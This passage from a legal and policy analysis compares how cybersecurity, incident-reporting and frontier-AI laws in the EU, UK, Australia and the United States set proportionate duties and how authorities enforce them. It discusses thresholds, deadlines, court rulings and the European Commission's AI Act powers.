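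The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would keep this structure and extend it to more firms. In a parliamentary speech on the Bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government defended the regulations' narrow scope, saying "We regulate only where we must". The Bill would add managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT), firms that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that it would also cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Capacity is easy to measure but is a rough guide to danger, since a small site could host an emergency service's only database.

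As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would also raise the maximum fine from £17 million to the greater of £17 million and 4% of worldwide turnover. It isn't yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

### Australia: the operator's own programme

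Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 spans 11 sectors (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*). Operators subject to its risk-management rules must maintain a written programme that identifies their risks and covers cyber, supply-chain, personnel and physical hazards, and they must comply with it.

Coverage depends on the type of asset and often on its size. A water utility's network, for instance, is critical if it serves at least 100,000 connections. The government can place the most important assets in a higher tier, called "systems of national significance", and then require their operators to run exercises or look for weaknesses in their systems.

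The programme must identify hazards that pose a "material risk" to the asset. The operator must then minimise or eliminate those risks so far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase also used in British workplace law. For cyber hazards, the operator must also comply with one of several named frameworks or an equivalent. One option is the lowest maturity level of the Essential Eight, a government list of basic precautions such as installing security updates and restricting administrator accounts. The operator's board must approve an annual report on the programme.

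An authority can easily prove that an operator has no programme, follows no framework or filed no report, but has more difficulty proving that the operator overlooked a material risk or could practicably have done more. Since December 2024 the government has been able to direct an operator to correct a seriously deficient programme. This power reduces the problem for future conduct but doesn't help punish an earlier failure.

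Good documents also don't guarantee good security. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists from 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Interviewees from all but one organisation said staff used AI tools without approval, and one estimated that 80% or 90% of people did. These estimates were informal, and interviewees reported no major incident as a result of such use. Still, a programme that lists every approved system would miss data an engineer had pasted into a public chatbot. An authority that read the programme but never inspected the workplace could easily conclude that the operator was complying.

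### The North American grid: deadlines by impact

The electricity grid in the United States and much of Canada has more prescriptive rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

Operators must classify their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, according to what the grid would lose if the systems failed or someone misused them. Large control centres' systems are high impact. The systems that run a power station of at least 1,500 megawatts are generally medium impact if losing them could quickly affect that much generation. Nobody has to estimate the likelihood of an attack, which is the least well measured input, but the rules therefore treat two equally large power stations alike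 even if attackers are much more interested in one of them.

Many of the duties have deadlines. For high- and medium-impact systems, an operator must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install the relevant ones or write a plan to reduce the danger another way. An auditor can prove a breach by comparing two dates, without having to show that the missing patch would have stopped an attack.

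These standards still leave some decisions to the operator, which chooses what goes into its alternative plan. A separate standard requires a plan for supply-chain risk but does not prescribe the terms of each contract. The tiers can also miss dangers, and their criteria need frequent revision because attackers can read them too. A 1,499-megawatt power station may have far lighter duties than one that is a megawatt larger. An attacker who disabled many low-impact sites at once could also cause a high-impact failure. NERC studied this possibility in 2022 and recommended stronger controls for low-impact systems.

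| System | What sets the tier | What an inspector can check directly | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Sector and size, with exceptions | Minimum measures, audit recommendations, compliance with orders | How strong each measure must be |
| UK regulations and the CAF | Sector thresholds, then the regulator's profile | Indicators for each outcome | Whether another method achieves the outcome |
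| Australian risk programmes | Type and size of asset, or a government declaration | The programme, the chosen framework, the annual report | Which risks are material and what is reasonably practicable |
| North American grid standards | Effect on the grid if a system fails | Dates, access records, system settings | Supply-chain plans and alternatives to patches |

### The enforcement record

These systems have produced surprisingly few public penalties, and the published record is patchy. Under NIS2, one reason is that many member states were late to write the directive into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them for failing to do so fully. ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the French National Assembly passed its version only on 17 November 2026, by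 464 votes to 64, and that a joint committee of both chambers still had to consider it. The law would cover more than 18,000 companies, and the French cybersecurity agency would phase in its checks over two years. France therefore cannot yet fine anyone under these provisions.

NIS2 requires governments to tell the Commission how many essential and important entities they have, and to send the EU's cybersecurity agency a summary of incidents every three months. It doesn't require similar reports on fines, and there seems to be no official EU-wide total for breaches of Article 21. There also appears to be no published fine under the British 2018 regulations. Authorities may still have acted, because they often keep inspections and orders confidential to avoid revealing an operator's weaknesses.

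In 2019 NERC published a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations by a power company it did not name. It rated only 13 of the violations as serious individually, but judged that all 127 together posed a serious risk. Since 2020, NERC and FERC have kept individual filings on cybersecurity violations confidential, so outsiders can no longer follow the penalties case by case. This secrecy may protect the grid, but it also prevents other operators from learning what led to a penalty.

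Data-protection cases provide more detail, and the law there uses similar words. In October 2025 the UK Information Commissioner fined Capita, an outsourcing company that administers pensions, £14 million after hackers stole the data of more than six million people. Capita's systems had raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against its own target of one hour. The Commissioner could use that target to show how far Capita had fallen short, without calculating the chance of an attack.

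Australia initially emphasised education over punishment in enforcing its infrastructure law, and there seems to be no reported court penalty for an inadequate risk programme. Australia's best-known security judgments come from financial and privacy law.

### How courts judge "appropriate" security

The leading European judgment concerns Bulgaria's tax authority. In 2019 hackers published personal data from its systems about more than six million people. One of those people, whom the court called VB, sued the authority for about €510 over the fear that someone might misuse the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required the authority to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk.

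In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled in this case, C-340/21, that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. But a judge can't simply accept an organisation's claim that it followed good procedures. The judge must identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and examine whether the organisation's measures were appropriate to them, considering the state of the art and the cost.

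The organisation bears the burden of proving that its measures were appropriate. The court also rejected any general rule that an expert report is necessary or sufficient. These rulings help resolve the deadlock that Judge Tjoflat imagined in the American *LabMD* case, in which two equally qualified experts disagree about a missing safeguard. Under the GDPR, a claimant in VB's position would win on that point because the organisation would not have proved that its measures were appropriate.

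It is less certain that an authority could use the same argument to fine an infrastructure operator. C-340/21 concerned a claim for compensation. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the same court held that authorities can impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The GDPR also expressly requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the court relied on this in C-340/21 when it allocated the burden of proof. NIS2 has no equally general rule. It lets authorities demand evidence that a firm has implemented its security policies, but a court might still require the authority to prove that those policies were inadequate.

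An Australian court has also applied a security duty without a risk figure. In *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), Australia's financial regulator sued RI Advice, whose financial services licence covered a network of advisers. The advisers' practices had suffered nine cyber incidents between 2014 and 2020, and enquiries after the incidents found out-of-date antivirus software, missing backups and shared passwords. The law required "adequate" risk management systems. Justice Helen Rofe accepted that nobody can reduce cyber risk to zero, but held that adequate controls can materially reduce it to an acceptable level.

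Rofe didn't express that level as a number, and said technical experts, not the general public's expectations, should inform the assessment. The company had begun to improve its systems, but admitted it had taken too long to apply the improvements across its network. The case therefore depended partly on delay, which is easier to prove than the exact level of risk. She imposed no fine, but ordered the company to contribute A$750,000 to the regulator's costs and to have an outside expert identify any further measures it needed.

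In October 2025, Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, received the first civil penalty under Australia's Privacy Act. It had bought a smaller competitor, Medlab, in December 2021. About two months later, attackers stole data on more than 223,000 people from Medlab's systems and then published it. Medlab's firewall kept only an hour of logs, and staff could connect remotely without a second login factor. Australian Clinical Labs hadn't identified these weaknesses before the purchase, and it relied too heavily on an outside contractor after the attack.

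The Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million. Of this, A$4.2 million was for failing to take "reasonable steps" to protect the data, and the rest was for being too slow to assess the breach and give notice of it. Justice John Halley considered factors such as the sensitivity of health records, the company's size and the known threat of attacks. None of these required him to estimate the probability of this particular attack.

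The court also set the penalty without a formula for risk. It treated the failure as a separate contravention for each of the 223,000 people. Each contravention carried a maximum penalty of A$2.22 million, so the theoretical maximum was about A$495 billion. The A$4.2 million penalty amounts to roughly A$19 per person. The company and the regulator had agreed on the facts and jointly proposed the total, and the parties in *RI Advice* had also agreed on their orders, so neither judge had to choose between opposing experts on how much security was enough.

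## When must infrastructure operators report an incident?

The rest of Australian Clinical Labs' penalty was A$800,000 for failing to assess the breach quickly after the attack and A$800,000 for telling the privacy regulator too late. Neither amount depended on how good the company's security should have been. A notification duty requires a firm to tell an authority about an incident above a stated level of seriousness within a stated time. Because the incident has already happened and the law sets a deadline and a recipient, an authority can often prove from the dates alone that a firm broke the duty.

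Somebody usually has to judge whether an incident was serious enough to report and when the firm became "aware" of it. If a law leaves both judgments to the firm, the reporting duty can be almost as hard to enforce as a duty to take appropriate precautions.

### From incident to final report

Article 23 of the European Union's NIS2 directive applies to incidents, meaning events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An event that could have done this but didn't is a "near miss", which firms may report but don't have to.

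Firms must report only "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, either severe operational disruption or financial loss for the firm, or considerable damage to other people.

The words "capable of causing" cover compromises that could have led to severe disruption, but not near misses. Suppose an attacker emails malicious software to an engineer at a water company. If a filter blocks the email, that is a near miss. If the attacker gets into the pumping controls, he has compromised the system, even if staff remove him before he changes anything. The company must report this if he could have caused severe disruption. But the company has to judge what he could have done, so some of the difficulty of assessing risk remains.

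A firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In it, the firm must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a notification with an initial assessment of severity and impact. Within a month of that notification, it must send a final report on the likely cause and what the firm has done about it. If the incident is still going on at that point, the firm sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The authority should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and must offer advice if the firm asks for it.

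According to the European Commission's 2024 regulation for cloud providers and other digital firms, a firm is "aware" of a significant incident once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. The firm must assess suspicious events in a timely manner, including those that a customer or journalist points out, so it can't postpone the deadline by refusing to investigate. But the regulation doesn't specify how many hours the assessment may take.

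### Thresholds with numbers

The same regulation replaces much of the judgement about seriousness with figures. For the digital firms it covers, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €4 million therefore has a threshold of €200,000. Firms must count costs such as overtime, legal advice and lost revenue, but not fines or insurance premiums, and must estimate any losses they can't determine. Incidents with the same apparent cause count together if they occur at least twice within six months. For a firm with the €500,000 threshold, two such incidents that cost €300,000 each make one significant incident.

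Other thresholds depend on the service. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. A data centre operator must report any complete outage, however short. Outages due to scheduled maintenance don't have to be reported.

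Monitoring software can record most of these facts without anyone estimating a probability. Some results are arbitrary, since a harmless 31-minute outage at night is reportable, but a 29-minute one may not be even if it does damage. Some of the regulation's wording is also open to interpretation. A suspected malicious intrusion is significant if it is "capable of causing severe operational disruption", and the Commission gives the example of an attacker who gets in and waits to cause disruption later. The regulation does not cover hospitals and water companies, so they have only the directive's general test unless further rules specify more.

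### Data breaches and banks

The GDPR makes reporting the default. An organisation must notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that is unsure how serious a breach is therefore has a reason to report it. It must also document every breach, including those it doesn't report, so the authority can check the organisation's decisions later.

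The Irish data-protection authority had to decide what "aware" meant when it fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020. Twitter's American parent company had learned of a software bug over the Christmas holidays of 2018, but nobody told the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the authority the next day. The authority held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, and would have known if the group had followed its own procedures. The reporting deadline can therefore start before the responsible company learns of an incident, if the delay is due to a failure to pass on information internally.

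Banks, insurers and other financial firms report incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). An incident is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or meets at least two other thresholds, such as losses above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than two hours of downtime in a critical function. The two-threshold rule filters out incidents that are large in only one respect. The European Commission (2024) set separate time limits for initial, intermediate and final reports, and allowed firms to report significant cyber threats voluntarily.

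### The American rule that is still pending

In 2022 the U.S. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Act's reporting duties take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes a rule. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the review was still under way on 11 November, and the final terms were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

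CISA's draft CIRCIA regulations would require an organisation to report a "substantial" cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying. The incident must actually jeopardise an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". It is substantial if, for example, it seriously affects safety or significantly disrupts operations. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* points out that, unlike under the GDPR, it doesn't matter whether the incident affects personal data.

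Companies asked for narrower wording before CISA published the proposal. CISA (2024) summarised requests to limit reports to "confirmed incidents" or those that cause "actual harm", although at least one commenter warned that a narrow definition could give the agency an incomplete picture of the threat. Many also wanted "reasonable belief", which starts the reporting deadline, to mean a confirmed incident. This would spare firms from reporting false alarms, but it would give a later deadline to firms that investigated slowly.

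| Law | What a firm must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, loss or considerable damage | Awareness of the significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours |
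| DORA | An incident that affects critical services and meets further thresholds | Classification as major, and awareness of the incident | 4 hours after classification, normally no later than 24 hours after awareness; further reports follow |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Reasonable belief, or the payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment |

### An unexplained outage at hour 20

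Suppose a cloud provider's service fails completely at midnight on Monday, and its engineers confirm this by 1 a.m. The service is still down at 8 p.m. Nobody knows whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty update or broken hardware, and no customer has confirmed a loss.

In the EU, the outage became significant after 30 minutes, whatever its cause or cost. The provider was aware of this by 1 a.m., so its early warning is due at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, five hours from now. The provider can report that it doesn't know the cause. The fuller notification is due at 1 a.m. on Thursday.

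Under the American proposal, the provider may not have to report yet. A 20-hour outage is much more serious than the "short-term unavailability of a business system" that CISA thought would probably not be substantial, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*. But the provider only has to report if it also reasonably believes that something jeopardised its systems without lawful authority, and a faulty update by its own engineers probably wouldn't qualify. While an intrusion and a faulty update remain equally plausible, it can argue that it has no such belief. If it finds evidence of an intruder at hour 30, its report is due 72 hours later, at hour 102, but if it finds that an update was at fault, it may never have to report.

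CISA expects firms to do the preliminary analysis as soon as reasonably practicable, so the provider can't stop investigating. Even so, the European authority would hear about the attack up to 77 hours earlier, which could matter a lot if the same attacker were moving from one provider to the next. But it would also receive many reports of outages unrelated to any attack.

### Too few reports and too many

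Nobody can count unreported incidents directly, but a total of zero reports is suspicious. A former reporting standard for the North American grid covered only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". Operators reported none in 2015 or 2016, although a federal response team dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the wider energy sector in 2016 alone. FERC, the grid's regulator, thought the absence of reports suggested a gap in the reporting duty.

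FERC ordered a broader standard in 2018. In its review of the replacement, FERC explained that it covers malicious software on a relevant system even if the system still works. The replacement also covers attempts to compromise a system. Operators then asked what counted as an attempt, since attackers probe networks constantly. NERC's *CIP 008 6 Consideration of Comments* (2018) leaves that decision to each operator's own process. An auditor can check whether the operator has a process and followed it, but two operators could treat the same probe differently without either breaking the rule.

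The GDPR produced the opposite problem in Britain. A few months after it took effect in 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office's breach-reporting line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to an official that it didn't need to report. These calls took up officials' time, but a short conversation resolved them, whereas an authority can't call firms about incidents it doesn't know of.

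The American rule would be much larger in scale. CISA expected over 200,000 reports and more than $2.6 billion in costs by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is about $13,000 per report, although the total includes costs that firms would bear even without an incident, such as learning the rules. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which means roughly two reports for every three organisations over the whole period. Even at this modest rate, some reports could go unread if CISA has too few analysts. Research on the EU's earlier cybersecurity directive, which Galvão and colleagues summarise, found that reporting helps prompt a rapid response but that limited capacity and reluctance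 to report can hinder learning.

### How aviation got pilots to report near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

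The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA also agreed not to fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days and has a clean recent record. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

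NASA has since received well over a million reports and used them to issue warnings about specific hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings. It's harder to say how many lives this has saved. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft also improved, and after the Dulles crash the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground. No one can use voluntary reports to calculate how common a mistake is, because a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have become more willing to send them.

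Under EU law, aviation staff must report listed types of serious occurrence within 72 hours and can report lesser ones voluntarily. The law protects people who make either kind of report, unless they acted wilfully or with extreme negligence.

### Getting firms to tell the truth early

A 24-hour deadline is realistic only if the first report can be incomplete. NIS2 allows this by having firms report in stages, but it also treats providing false information as a serious infringement, so a firm's lawyers may want to wait until the facts are certain. An authority can make such delays less likely by asking only for what the firm knows at each stage and treating later corrections as normal.

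Thresholds based on observable facts make it easier to punish firms for not reporting, but an authority still has to find the unreported incidents. The GDPR's requirement to document every breach helps. The American proposal would require firms to keep records for two years, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) describes these as records related to reported incidents. Such records would do little to help an authority find a firm that wrongly decided it had nothing to report.

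Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" doesn't increase a firm's liability. An authority therefore can't treat a report as an admission, but it may still be able to investigate the weaknesses that the report describes. For an important entity, the report may trigger supervision. A firm with poor security thus has a reason not to report an incident, although it risks a separate penalty for failing to do so.

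CIRCIA gives stronger protection to firms that report. Government agencies generally can't use information obtained solely through a report to take regulatory action against the firm that sent it. If a firm doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and may pass it to regulators or prosecutors. A firm that expects CISA to learn of the incident anyway is therefore better off reporting it first.

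Near misses need lighter treatment, because a duty to report every blocked email would overwhelm any authority. NIS2 makes these reports voluntary and lets authorities deal with mandatory ones first. A voluntary report can't lead to additional obligations for the firm that sends it. But NIS2 doesn't require authorities to waive penalties for violations that the report reveals, or governments to provide an intermediary like NASA. A water company that stops an attack therefore has less reason to report it than an American pilot has to report a mistake.

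## What do the laws on frontier AI require in proportion to risk, and who can enforce them?

Legislators have specified which frontier AI developers must comply and which documents they must produce, but not how much risk is too much, much as they did with water and power companies. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risk, and the European Commission can enforce this with large fines. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules.

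### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this means a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

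Lawyers could dispute every part of that definition, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

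A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

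Like the 250-employee threshold in NIS2, this number is easy to check and only loosely related to danger. A model just under the threshold can be more capable than one just over it if its developer used better data or methods. The Act allows for some mistakes by letting a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission change the threshold as technology develops.

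### A duty to mitigate, but by how much?

Article 55 contains the main safety duties. As worded in RGPD's *Article 55*, it requires a developer to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document its attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from developing the model. Finally, it must report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

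Some of these requirements are fixed. A developer with no record of adversarial testing is in breach, and the Commission can prove that without estimating any risk. But "state of the art" and "adequate" are open to interpretation, and the law doesn't specify how far a developer must "mitigate" a risk, so a 1% reduction would satisfy the literal wording.

Article 55 doesn't use the word "proportionate" either. Article 56 does, saying that codes of practice should contain measures for managing systemic risks, and that these measures should be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The EU therefore spells out its proportionality duty for frontier AI mainly in a voluntary code.

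Developers that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, they must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they follow an official European standard. The developer must therefore explain how it complies, as employers must under British law, but the Act doesn't say that a developer automatically loses if its explanation fails. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; Meta did not sign.

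### The developer decides what is acceptable

The final Code's safety and security chapter sets out how to reach the decision that Article 55 leaves open. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether each is acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

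To make the decision, the signatory normally defines risk tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For biology, a signatory might define the lowest tier as repeating what textbooks contain, the next as saving a trained biologist several weeks, and the highest as enabling a beginner to make a known virus. Its framework would state which safeguards make the risk acceptable in each tier.

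The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with that risk. This requirement is strict because the drawbacks of a delay don't make the risk acceptable.

However, the developer chooses where the tiers begin and how large the margin is. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, but two developers could choose differently and both follow the Code. A measurable tier can also be hard to apply, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

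Signatories can skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, score higher on relevant quick tests, or have any known feature that would increase the risk.

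Comparing a new model with an older one that has already been assessed saves money when a full assessment would probably repeat the earlier result. It also shows how a proportionality duty can work without an absolute measure of risk, because it is often easier to tell which of two models is more capable than how dangerous either one is. But a mistake about the older model carries over to every model the developer compares with it.

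The Code's fixed requirements mostly concern paperwork. The European Commission has set up a secure platform where developers submit their frameworks and a "model report" for each model. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. An official can check whether a report arrived on time without deciding whether the risk it describes is acceptable.

### Could "acceptable" mean "reasonably practicable"?

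Legal scholarship from 2026 proposes one way to make the Act's open terms more specific, which is to interpret "appropriate" measures and "acceptable" risk using the British reasonably practicable test. On this reading, the Act bans the most dangerous AI uses and leaves the least dangerous largely alone. For uses in between, the gross disproportion test determines how far a company must reduce the risk.

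This reading concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or helps to run a water supply, not the general-purpose models that Article 55 covers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Therefore, no court will apply the reading to a high-risk system for some time.

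Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This may be stricter than the British test because it doesn't mention cost. The Act also has no equivalent of the British rule that puts the burden of proof on the employer.

The reading would be even harder to transfer to frontier models. Article 55 doesn't contain the word "acceptable". The Code does, but it defines acceptability mainly through capability tiers, without comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit. A developer that rejected a safeguard as too expensive might win under the British test and still breach its commitments under the Code.

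### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer of the model in the earlier example, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would therefore have duties in the EU but not in either state. Illinois' SB 315 uses much the same approach and adds independent audits.

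| Law | Who must comply | What is fixed | What is open | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report at release, deadlines for reporting incidents | Which risks are "material", and which thresholds and safeguards a framework should contain | Up to $1 million per violation |
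| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | A published framework, filings with a state office, a deadline for reporting incidents | Largely the same questions as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | A published framework and an independent audit | How demanding the framework must be | Civil penalties |

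SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of helping to kill 60 people, its developer could argue that this risk isn't material.

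California and New York both considered a more direct duty. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to the law California had enacted.

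A prosecutor enforcing that ban would have had to show how likely the harm was and what likelihood is unreasonable. The court in *Johnson* struck down the American sentencing clause because of the same two uncertainties. Under the final laws, state officials can instead compare a developer's conduct with the framework it published. This duty is easier to enforce, but officials cannot object to a clear framework on the grounds that it is too lenient.

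The penalties are also small relative to the size of these companies. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million for breaching the AI Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A small fine may still matter if it brings bad publicity, but it is unlikely to change a decision to release a model worth billions.

### Does infrastructure security law apply too?

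Some frontier developers probably also have duties under infrastructure security law. NIS2 covers cloud providers, which it defines broadly enough to include providers of software that customers use over the internet, so it may cover a company that sells remote access to a model. If so, a large company of this kind would be an essential entity. Data centre operators also have duties under NIS2, but the directive isn't meant to cover a data centre that a company runs only for itself. If a developer rents its computers, the company it rents them from may have the data-centre duties instead.

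Britain's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover large AI training sites, which easily exceed its 10-megawatt threshold for private data centres. Governments could also single out a developer by upgrading it to an essential entity under NIS2 or by placing its assets in Australia's higher tier for nationally significant assets.

In particular, designation would let a NIS2 authority carry out random inspections and audits, which would help prevent thieves from copying a model's parameters and running it without the developer's safeguards. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems. But its powers over general-purpose models are to demand information and evaluate the model.

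But infrastructure law protects a company's own systems and the people who rely on them. If a customer plans an attack on someone else using a model that is working normally, the developer's systems are as secure as before. NIS2 does not require a cloud provider to test whether its model can help make a virus. Designation would therefore strengthen the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 but do little for the duty to mitigate other systemic risks.

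### The Commission's four powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, so the release date can decide whether the Commission has a case.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal compliance discussions as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office can use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

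*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even without evidence of a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it has insufficient information or wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission can require, including source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

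The power to order changes has a gap. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a developer. The first is "appropriate measures" to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The second is measures to mitigate a risk, where the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

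The first power listed in Article 93 does not mention Article 55. If the AI Office concludes from a developer's report that a model's biology filter is too weak, it apparently has to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it can require a better filter. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the most drastic measure takes fewer steps than the mild one. A court reviewing a recall would probably still want to know why the Commission hadn't tried something less severe.

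The European Commission can avoid part of this problem by accepting binding commitments from a developer, or by fining it under *Article 101*, which allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model and disobeying an Article 93 request are each grounds for a fine, and none requires the Commission to prove how dangerous the model is.

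Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the developer made in the Code, so a firm that signed can cite them in its favour. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

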